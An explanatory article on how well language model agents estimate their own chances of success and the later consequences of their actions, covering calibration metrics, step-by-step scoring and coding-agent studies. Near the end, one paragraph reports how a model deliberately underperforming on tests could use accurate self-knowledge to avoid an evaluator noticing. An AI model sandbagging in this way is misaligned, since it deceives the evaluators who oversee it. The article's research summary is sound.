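# Can language model agents say how unsure they are about long-horizon consequences?

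## What would it mean for an agent to state its uncertainty about consequences?

A language model agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, receives the results and chooses what to do next. The tools may be a command line, a web browser or a company's internal software. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and it may take dozens or hundreds of actions. People who give an agent work would like to know how sure it is before it does something they cannot undo, and most models will give a figure, such as "85% confident", if asked. The figure's usefulness depends on what it refers to, and for an agent "how sure are you?" can mean at least four things.

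Suppose a company tells an agent to delete the unused accounts from its login system. The agent lists the accounts, finds forty that nobody has logged into for six months, and prepares the first deletion command. One could now ask:

1. Is this command right? It is right if the syntax is correct and it removes the account the agent means to remove. The system's response usually settles the matter within seconds.
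2. Will the task succeed? This is eventual success: whether the whole run reaches its goal, by whatever check the company applies at the end. Here the check might be that no account idle for six months remains.
3. What is true of the accounts that the agent cannot see? The list shows login dates. It does not show that one account belongs to an employee on parental leave, or that a script uses another once a quarter to send invoices. Facts of this kind, which hold in the agent's world but which it has not observed, make up the hidden environment state.
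4. What will the deletion cause later? If the script loses its account, invoices stop at the end of the quarter, perhaps ten weeks after the run ended.

Whether a command is correct, whether the task eventually succeeds and what side effects follow are separate questions. An agent can mistype a command, read the error message, try again and still complete the task. It can also issue the right command to delete the invoicing account and pass the run's check, but leave the company unpaid. If the agent states 97% confidence at the end of that run, it may be right about eventual success, but the figure does not measure the risk to the invoices. Learning about hidden state, such as a script that uses the account, would not necessarily tell the agent whether the script has a fallback or whether an administrator can restore a deleted account within thirty days. Most research measures eventual success,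 which a test can check when the run ends, and far less of it concerns side effects.

### What the agent sees and what it has to infer

The usual mathematical model of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker never sees the full state of the world. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to language model agents. The agent forms a plan from its goal and its current picture of the environment, then turns the plan into an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. In the paper's example, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and network delay or a system error leaves them on the other 10%. The agent observes part of the new state, updates its memory and its picture of the environment, and repeats the process.

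Lin and colleagues call that picture a belief state and describe it in words, as the agent's subjective understanding of its environment. The mathematical theory has a stricter definition. A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far:

b(s) = P(s | history)

Suppose one in ten idle accounts is still used by a script. An agent searches the company's code for the name of one idle account and finds nothing. If the search catches 80% of the scripts that exist and never returns a false match, it finds nothing with probability 0.2 for an account in use and with probability 1 for an unused one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a script depends on the account falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 2.2%.

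A forecast of consequences needs this distribution and something more, namely an estimate of what the action would do in each possible state:

P(harm | history, action) = Σ b(s) × P(harm | s, action), summed over the states s

So an agent can misjudge harm because it is wrong about which accounts are in use, or because it is right about that but wrong about what happens when an account in use disappears.

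A language model may not hold anything like b(s). It has the text of the history and its activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes that text. The belief state is best used as a standard of comparison, since it is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same history. The formal model also contains a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Lin and colleagues justify it partly by the fact that distant events are harder to predict. That may be a sensible reason to discount rewards when setting an agent's objective, but it is a poor reason to leave the invoices out of a forecast, because a statement of uncertainty should convey how hard they are to predict.

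### Three ways to get an estimate

The simplest method is to ask the model for its stated confidence, a probability or certainty word that it writes out on request. This requires no access to the model's internals and works for any of the four questions, including what will happen next quarter. Its weakness is that the answer can change with the form of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put factual and mathematical questions to five models of the Qwen2.5 family and asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. If all three formats measured the same thing, they should have ranked the questions in much the same order, but the rank correlations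 between them were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they chose to pass in 27% of those cases, even though anyone with a 90% chance of being right would expect to gain by answering. These models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the instability may well be milder in current ones.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a question takes a yes or no, one can read off the probability of "yes" without asking the model for a number. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for longer outputs, because they then describe the wording. For example, the tokens in an agent's command to delete a particular account may have probabilities near 1 simply because the account's name appears in the list just above. These probabilities are good evidence about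 what the agent will type, but they don't indicate who uses the account.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the chance of success, from a network's activations. It requires access to the network and past examples with known outcomes. It can also predict well by picking up on the wording of the input rather than the model's own uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answers to a question would vary between attempts. On factual questions, the probes worked from very early layers of the network. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did as well as the probe did at that early stage. Similarly, a probe on an agent could learn that tasks mentioning databases tend to fail, which would be useful but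 wouldn't show how the agent assesses the current run.

In a fourth method, Ghosh and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and checked how far the answers agreed. This takes little compute for a trivia question. For an agent, each sample is a whole run, and deleting the same forty accounts ten times is possible only in a copy of the system.

### How to score a forecast

Every method produces a set of probabilities that can be compared with outcomes. Here are five invented runs and the forecasts of two invented agents.

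| Run | Outcome | Agent A's forecast | Agent B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | success | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | success | 60% | 85% |
| 4 | failure | 60% | 85% |
| 5 | failure | 60% | 85% |

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the outcomes it gives a 70% chance should happen. Agent A is perfectly calibrated because it gave a 60% chance of success on each of five runs, and three succeeded. Agent B is overconfident because its stated confidence averages 89%, but it succeeds 60% of the time.

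Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this. To calculate it, one groups the forecasts into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. Agent A's ECE is 0. Agent B has a bin at 95%, where both runs succeeded (a gap of 5 points), and a bin at 85%, where one of three succeeded (a gap of about 52 points). Its ECE is (2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.517) / 5 = 0.33.

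Forecasts can also be judged on discrimination, which is how well they rank successes above failures, regardless of their average level. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table contains six pairs of one success and one failure. Agent A ties on all six and scores 0.5. Agent B ranks four correctly and ties on two, so it scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

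The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), is sensitive to both virtues, and lower is better. Agent A gets 0.24 and Agent B 0.29, so on this score the agent that cannot tell its runs apart comes out ahead. But B's fault is the easier one to repair. Replace its 95% with 100% and its 85% with 33%, and the Brier score falls to 0.13 with the ranking unchanged. No relabeling of A's forecasts can help, because they are all the same. (With five runs such a repair would be fitting to noise. In practice one needs a good number of past runs on similar tasks, and the hope that the next task resembles them.)

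The same problem appears in real data. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all the signals, stated confidence, once calibrated, had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers. Stated confidence did better on this measure largely because it stayed near the overall success rate of 28%, much as Agent A does. In nine of ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50%. Its resolution, a component of the Brier score that rewards separating likely successes from likely failures, was half that of sampling agreement, and its Brier score was worse, at 0.171 against 0.147. Readers can therefore learn little from a low calibration error unless it is reported with some measure of discrimination.

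Someone deciding whether to let an agent proceed needs both a good ranking of the risks and accurate probabilities. Suppose removing an idle account saves the company $5 and breaking a script costs it $1,000. If the risk of breaking a script is 2.2%, the expected loss is $22, which exceeds the saving, so the agent should leave the account alone or ask somebody. But if the agent estimates the risk at 0.1%, it calculates an expected loss of $1 and goes ahead. Good ranking would show which accounts to worry about first, but deciding whether to stop requires an accurate probability.

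### From one answer to a hundred steps

All of these measures were developed for single predictions, in which one answer to one question is marked. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that the research on abstention, which lets a model decline when its confidence is low, does not transfer directly to agents. An agent deciding whether to stop has to account for uncertainty from its earlier steps and for actions it can no longer reverse. Unlike a wrong sentence in a chat, deleting a record changes something outside the conversation, perhaps permanently. Later steps also depend on assumptions that nobody checked at earlier ones. In the example, the agent may write "forty unused accounts" in its notes as a guess and, thirty steps later, treat that guess as an established fact.

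A small difference in confidence about each step can determine whether a long task will probably fail or probably succeed. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing a task that requires 100 correct steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. In ordinary speech there is hardly a difference between being "99% sure" and "99.9% sure" about a command, and a model that states its confidence in round numbers cannot express it.

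The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't in real runs. A 99% success rate per step is compatible with any chance of an error-free run from 0 to 99%. The chance is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, and 0 if every run contains exactly one error. Errors with a shared cause, such as a confusing system or a misread instruction, raise the chance. Suppose half of all systems are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but the chance of an error-free run is now 90% on easy systems and 15% on hard ones, or about 53% overall. An agent that could tell which kind of system it was working in could report the figure for that kind, which would be far more useful than the average.

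The tendency of errors to cause further errors doesn't lower the chance of a flawless run, as long as the 99% describes each step given that every earlier step went well. The first error has already spoiled the run. Later errors do matter for recovery. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, effective reliability rises to 99.5% per step and the 37% becomes 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the figure is 90%. An agent can repair a mistyped command because the system returns an error message, but mistakenly deleting the invoicing account is harder to notice because the system reports success.

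The same calculation applies to side effects, though recovery helps less there. After the search of the company's code, each idle account still had a 2.2% chance of being in use. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the forty deletions breaks something is 58%. An agent could correctly be 98% sure about each account, finish the task and pass the check, yet more likely than not have done some damage.

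### What models do with questions they cannot answer

Research on stated confidence began with single answers, and none of the studies described here involved a model acting over many steps. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The same year Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained the model GPT-3 to state its confidence in words along with its answers to arithmetic problems. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that, for chat models trained on human feedback, the confidence a model wrote out was often better calibrated than its token probabilities. In 2024, however, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident when they put their confidence into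 words, across a range of prompting methods.

The most up-to-date figures for recent models come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a model admits ignorance. The benchmark, built for the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A right answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining leaves it unchanged. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the benchmark came out, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October 2026, which lowered scores by two points on average.

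The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have said that it did not know. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop in 2026 from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports much lower rates for Google's models, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

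These rates only partly measure honesty. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest score on the benchmark, answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. But when Fable gives an answer, it is right about 87% of the time, against about 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The two models do differ, but by much less than their hallucination rates of 57% and 11% suggest. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a model improves its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above one half, so even a perfectly calibrated model would sometimes guess and be wrong. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

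Because the benchmark records only whether a model answered or declined, it cannot show whether claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It does show that greater ability has not automatically made models more willing to admit ignorance, even on questions with settled answers. The agent with forty accounts to delete is in a harder position, because stopping at the twenty-fifth would leave the system partly cleaned up, which may cause its own problems. But unlike a model taking a closed-book quiz, the agent can look for the answer by searching the code for the account's name or asking the finance department.

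## How do you score a forecast made partway through a long task?

When an agent searches the company's code for an account's name, its chance of success changes with what it finds. Forecasts of 60% at step 3 and 95% at step 30 can both be right in the same run. The outcome comes only at the end, so an evaluator has to compare a series of probabilities with a single success or failure.

### What the forecast should equal

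Let h_t be the history at step t, meaning the task and everything the agent has done and observed so far. The agent's stated confidence at that step, c_t, should then be

c_t = P(success | h_t)

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains agents toward this target. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) explains it as how often the same agent would succeed if it continued many times from the same history. The agent must be the same because a stronger one might succeed where this one would fail. Continuing from copies of one real system gives a slightly different number, because the same accounts are in use in every copy, while the target averages over all the systems that could have produced the history, weighted by the belief state.

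*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates the chance that a run succeeded, using its complete record after the run has finished. This estimate can help someone decide whether to accept the agent's work, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion during the run.

It can be hard to judge whether an individual step is correct. Long tasks usually allow many routes to the goal, so, as Hathidara argues, several different actions may be right at the same point. For example, an agent can search the code before or after asking the finance department. A step's value may also depend on later events, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Exporting the list of accounts, for instance, looks like wasted effort until somebody needs to restore an account.

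Even if everyone agreed on the labels, well-calibrated confidence in each step would not give a well-calibrated forecast for the run. The result also depends on how the errors are linked, as with the agent that gets 99% of its steps right. One could instead label a step correct whenever success is still possible after it. Multiplying these labels would give the run's outcome, but nobody can observe them during the run, and estimating them brings back the original problem of forecasting the outcome partway through.

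### A score for the whole series

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability and a worse one by stating anything else. The squared error behind the Brier score has this property. If the true chance of success is p and the forecaster states c, the expected error is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when c = p, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Absolute error instead rewards false certainty. If the chance of success is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an average absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an average absolute error of only 0.30.

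The Trajectory Proper Score of Raghu and colleagues applies a strictly proper rule S to the forecast at every step and adds up the results:

Score = Σ w_t × S(c_t, outcome), summed over the steps t

The weights w_t are positive and usually sum to 1. With squared error, lower is better, though the paper reverses the sign. Suppose a run of three steps fails. A forecaster who stated a 0.9 chance of success at every step has a mean error of 0.81. One who stated 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has errors of 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.19. This single failure doesn't prove that 0.9 was wrong at the first step, because one in ten runs should fail even when 0.9 is correct. Only a difference that persists over many runs is good evidence about the forecasters.

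The total is strictly proper because, given the history at any step, only the true probability minimizes the expected error at that step. With positive weights, the expected total is therefore smallest only when every forecast equals the true probability at its step. This holds even if the steps are dependent and all the forecasts concern the same outcome. The weights must be positive because the forecaster could state any probability at a step with zero weight without changing the total.

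Evaluators can otherwise choose the weights based on what they care about. By default, Raghu and colleagues decrease the weights linearly, which for three steps gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. These weights raise the second forecaster's score from 0.19 to 0.24. They favor early steps because a bad forecast there can affect later actions and the chance to recover. For an agent that deletes accounts, it may make more sense to put most of the weight just before the first deletion.

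Scoring the average of a run's forecasts can penalize honesty. In an example from the same paper, the true chance is 50% at the first step and moves to either 70% or 30% at the second. Honest forecasts average 60% or 40%, although the best final estimate is 70% or 30%. A forecaster would score better by exaggerating the second forecast to 90% or 10%, which brings the average to 70% or 30%.

Raghu and colleagues also tested how much the choice of score matters in practice. They ran the model Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of conversations in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated user, and analyzed 201 completed runs, of which 44% succeeded. The model's stated confidence clustered around 90%, 95% and 100%. A standard recalibration, fitted on other runs, changed these to 33%, 34% and 47%. This corrected severe overconfidence, which AUROC does not measure, so AUROC barely changed,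 from 0.62 to 0.61. The Trajectory Proper Score with squared error improved from 0.543 to 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.247 from stating the overall success rate at every step.

### What to do with unfinished runs

Benchmarks usually stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, which leaves some runs with no outcome to score. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Raghu and colleagues had 308 usable runs, and 145 of them reached the limit of 30 steps. The completed runs took about ten steps on average, so dropping the unfinished ones would probably remove the harder tasks from the evaluation. Average stated confidence differed by less than one percentage point between completed and unfinished runs, so it would not have revealed this.

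The exact solution treats an unfinished run as part success and part failure. If q is the chance that the agent would have succeeded from the point where it stopped, each forecast receives

q × S(c_t, success) + (1 − q) × S(c_t, failure)

Finding q would require continuing the run many times. In their main analysis, Raghu and colleagues instead set q to zero, which counts every unfinished run as a failure. They acknowledge that the score then rewards forecasting the chance of success within the limit, which may be lower than the chance of success without one. For a company with a fixed budget, success within the limit may well be the better thing to forecast, but the agent should be told the limit before it answers.

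Both methods assume that knowing a run was stopped doesn't help predict its outcome once you know its history. This holds for a fixed limit, but not for a monitor that halts runs because they look hopeless. The researchers excluded another 192 WebShop runs because the system could not read the agent's output, which may itself have been a sign that those runs were going badly.

### Why average confidence should not drift

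Suppose a forecaster is calibrated at step t, so that of the runs to which it gives confidence c, a share c succeeds. By the law of total expectation, its average confidence is

Σ c × P(c_t = c) = Σ P(success | c_t = c) × P(c_t = c) = P(success)

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so a calibrated agent's average confidence over a set of runs must stay at the overall success rate from the first step to the last, apart from chance variation. If an agent's confidence averages 85% at step 1 and 60% at step 5, it was miscalibrated at one or both of those steps. We can tell this without knowing how any of the runs turned out, as long as none ended between the two steps.

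An agent's confidence should change during a single run. Suppose an agent is 70% sure it will succeed at its task and is about to run a test that it thinks has a 60% chance of passing. If a pass would raise its confidence to 90% and a failure would lower it to 40%, its average confidence after the test is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, the same as before. If the agent knows that either result would raise its confidence, it should already be more confident.

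Average confidence has to include runs that have ended, counted as 100% if they succeeded and 0% if they failed. Otherwise it can drift even when the forecasts are well calibrated. For example, if half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and finish by step 10, while the rest have a 30% chance and take longer, average confidence among the runs still going should fall from 60% to 30%. A steady average also doesn't prove calibration, since an agent that always states 90% never changes its stated confidence, even if it usually fails.

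If a forecaster makes full use of its history, nothing it already knows should predict the direction of its next change. This is a stricter requirement than calibration. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests it by regressing the change in a model's belief on its starting belief, which should give a slope of zero. The paper used forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers, and a second model rated the beliefs expressed at the start and end of the reasoning. Positive slopes were common, meaning that the higher a belief started, the more it tended to rise. These were mostly single stretches of reasoning or debates, so the results don't establish that agents do the same over a long run. The test could still be useful for long runs because it also detects forgetting. An agent that starts with informed forecasts and later gives the average success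 rate every time can be calibrated throughout, but its slope would be negative.

The argument applies to the probability of any event, such as the probability that a deletion stops the invoices. When nobody will observe a side effect for months, drift in the forecast is one of the few signs of miscalibration available during the run.

Combining all steps in one calibration measure can hide errors at individual steps. If forecasts of 70% come true 60% of the time at step 5 and 80% of the time at step 30, the two errors may cancel. Lin, Lan and colleagues therefore require calibration at each step separately, among the runs that reach it. In their experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, combining the steps hid overconfidence late in the runs. However, few runs last that long, and expected calibration error (ECE) tends to be too high when measured on small groups. When they simulated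 a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same group sizes, this upward bias accounted for most of the apparent difference in ECE between late steps and all steps combined.

### What a good ranking may be based on

Forecasts can rank successes above failures without containing any information about how a run is going. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at a run, and simply gives every attempt its task's success rate, states 90% for the first task and 10% for the second. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs:

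| Success came from | Failure came from | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | correct |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | wrong |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC, which uses all the pairs, is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same model. All 18 of those pairs are ties, so it is 0.50, the same as guessing. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model, then

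pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC of the remaining pairs

Here w is 18%, but it was below 0.07% in the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. With w that small, a monitor that improved from guessing to perfect on runs of the same task would raise pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. Many benchmarks have only one attempt per task, which makes w zero. Bulut (2026) notes in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled score on such a benchmark cannot by itself show that a predictor learned anything from the attempt.

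A proper score doesn't remove this confound. On the two programming tasks, the predictor that ignores the run has a Brier score of 0.09, against 0.25 for always stating 50%. That low score is deserved, because the predictor's probabilities are accurate. They would help a company choose which tasks to give the agent, but not which of ten attempts to stop. On that second problem, early monitors and probes have mostly done little better than guessing. Within-task AUROC requires repeated attempts, however, and can use only tasks with both a success and a failure, which were 22% to 41% of the task and model combinations in these collections.

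The number of steps taken so far can also make success easy to predict. Suppose successful runs last 10 steps and failed ones 30. If every step counts as a separate forecast, all the forecasts after step 10 come from failures, and a baseline that rates success as more likely at earlier steps gets an AUROC of 0.83. Hathidara found almost the same in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where this baseline reached a pooled AUROC of 0.82 and the untrained agent's stated confidence reached 0.74. When only attempts at the same task were compared, the baseline still scored higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. Depth-matched within-task AUROC compares forecasts only at the same step of the same task. The baseline then scores exactly 0.50, because it rates those forecasts equally, and the agent's confidence scored 0.63.

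Long runs are a sign of trouble, so an agent's confidence should often fall as the steps add up. But we can get that information from a step counter without asking the agent.

Some evaluations mistakenly make forecasts at a fixed fraction of a run's final length, such as 25%. That is step 5 in a run of 20 steps and step 25 in a run of 100, so the amount of history reveals the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure monitor called Automata and measured an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.566 at a fixed step with a similar amount of history. Final length alone scored 0.614.

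The weights in the Trajectory Proper Score can also make the score depend on a run's final length. Raghu and colleagues make the weights sum to 1 within each run, but their proof covers only runs of a fixed length. Suppose success and failure are equally likely, and that successes take 10 steps and failures 30. With equal weights inside each run, the first forecast counts for 1/10 of a success's score but only 1/30 of a failure's. A forecaster then gets the best average score by starting at 75%, although the true chance is 50%. Giving each step number the same weight in every run avoids this, but long runs then count for more.

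## Can coding agents tell whether they will succeed?

Coding tasks are convenient for checking an agent's forecasts because automatic tests show at the end whether the code works. In two studies, models estimated their chances of success on coding tasks before, during and after the work, and in both, their estimates were far higher than their actual success rates. Both studies covered only whether the code would eventually pass the tests, not side effects.

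### Forecasts before any code exists

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) first tested models on single answers. The researchers asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark in a single attempt. They told each model not to solve the problem yet, and warned it that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The same model then wrote the code in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off private reasoning in models that have it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning and reported the result as a forecast.

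Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at ranking the tasks they would solve above those they would fail. Among the Llama and GPT models, the more capable ones were not clearly less overconfident or better at ranking tasks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose and ranking tended to improve, though most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

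### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

To test how models act on their forecasts, Barkan and colleagues next offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether it was correct. Everything from earlier contracts stayed in the conversation.

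Since a failure cost as much as a success earned, a model that only wanted to maximize its average profit should have accepted whenever its chance of success was above 50%. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. With nine contracts there are 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and they used each order once. Half the contracts were therefore solvable at every position, whatever had come before. Accepting everything earned nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would have made $0.50 per contract. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built this set, so they replaced the tasks that did not fit those two models.)

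The models differed greatly in what they learned. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective and by the fifth contract accepted about half, which is the ideal rate. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made the largest gains in profit. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected its stated confidence, which still averaged more than 50% on the ninth contract.

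Sonnet 3.5 earned more although its AUROC did not improve. This may seem odd, since turning down contracts at random would not have helped. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

(a − b) / 2

A model that accepts every contract has a = b = 1 and earns nothing, however well its confidence ranks them. Suppose it instead declines the contracts it is least sure of, and ends up accepting 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones. It now earns $0.20 per contract. Its ranking hasn't changed, but its original threshold for accepting contracts was too low to make use of it.

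Some features of the experiment made the task easier for the models. The instructions said that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that the models should be more judicious afterward. The contracts also left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, which are probably the hardest to predict. Another feature made the task harder. A model that declined a contract never found out whether it would have succeeded, so a cautious model had less to learn from.

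Barkan and colleagues then examined whether the decisions made sense given the stated probabilities. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a threshold of confidence above which the model accepted and below which it declined. Such thresholds accounted for nearly all decisions. At the threshold, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having earned w dollars, and p is the threshold, then

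p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

which can be rearranged to

[u(w + 1) − u(w)] / [u(w) − u(w − 1)] = (1 − p) / p

With a threshold of 80%, the right-hand side is 0.25, so a dollar gained is worth a quarter as much as a dollar lost. The researchers found that all the models were risk-averse in this sense. They concluded that the models made more or less rational decisions but lost money because they overestimated their chances of success.

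This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The ratio (1 − p) / p is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the method always implies that the model prefers more money to less. The real evidence is the consistency of the thresholds, and part of that may come from the format, because the model wrote its probability and decision on the same line. A model that accepts nearly everything also fits a very low threshold almost automatically.

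A model that declines after stating an 80% chance of success may be risk-averse, or it may be acting as if its chance were closer to even. The data fit both explanations. If the second is right, a supervisor would learn more about an agent's chances from its choices than from its stated confidence. Sonnet 3.5's results suggest the second, since its acceptance rate fell to about the right level while its stated confidence fell much less.

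Better forecasts of its own success could also help a model hide its ability. Barkan and colleagues describe a model that deliberately scores low on a test, perhaps to seem harmless. Suppose it is aiming for 50% and believes it could score 90%, but could really score only 60%. It would make an honest attempt at five in nine tasks and score about 33%. Evaluators might notice such a large shortfall, which the model could avoid if it knew its own ability.

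### Forecasts after every tool call

The third experiment used long tasks. Barkan and colleagues ran ten models, counting a model with and without reasoning as two, on 499 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. In each problem, an agent receives a description of a fault and has to change the project's code to fix it. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call it had to state the chance that it would eventually fix the fault, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its work. The instructions said that the agent would be judged on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether it succeeded.

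All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. A calibrated agent's average forecast should stay the same throughout the work, so the rise in the Sonnet models' average forecasts was a mistake, even though the agents had seen more of the code by then.

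The Sonnet models ranked tasks better in the early steps, but their AUROC later fell below its starting value. Their confidence first rose quickly on the problems they would solve, then rose slowly on the ones they would fail, which closed the gap. Several Sonnet models regained some of the lost AUROC when asked to reflect on the submitted work. For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), the final estimate ranked tasks significantly better than the one after the first tool call. Models that reasoned before answering did no better overall than those that did not, although models could no longer spoil the experiment by using their reasoning to solve the task in advance.

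Each model attempted each problem only once, so these AUROCs may reflect how hard the problems were and not how the attempts were going.

### A second agent as the judge

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used harder tasks, sampling 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes 107 lines in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100. For every attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read the project's files and history but could not run code, since that might have revealed the test results.

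This second agent made its estimate at different points. Before the attempt, it saw only the problem and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterward, it saw the finished change and reviewed it either in the ordinary way or with instructions to look for bugs. The average estimates were as follows.

| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
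|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Estimates from an ordinary review of finished work were two to three and a half times the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. The estimates made before the attempt and in the two kinds of review had Brier scores between 0.26 and 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 from always answering "50%".

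Overconfidence could be corrected if the estimates ranked the attempts well, but they did not do so reliably. The table gives AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
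| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

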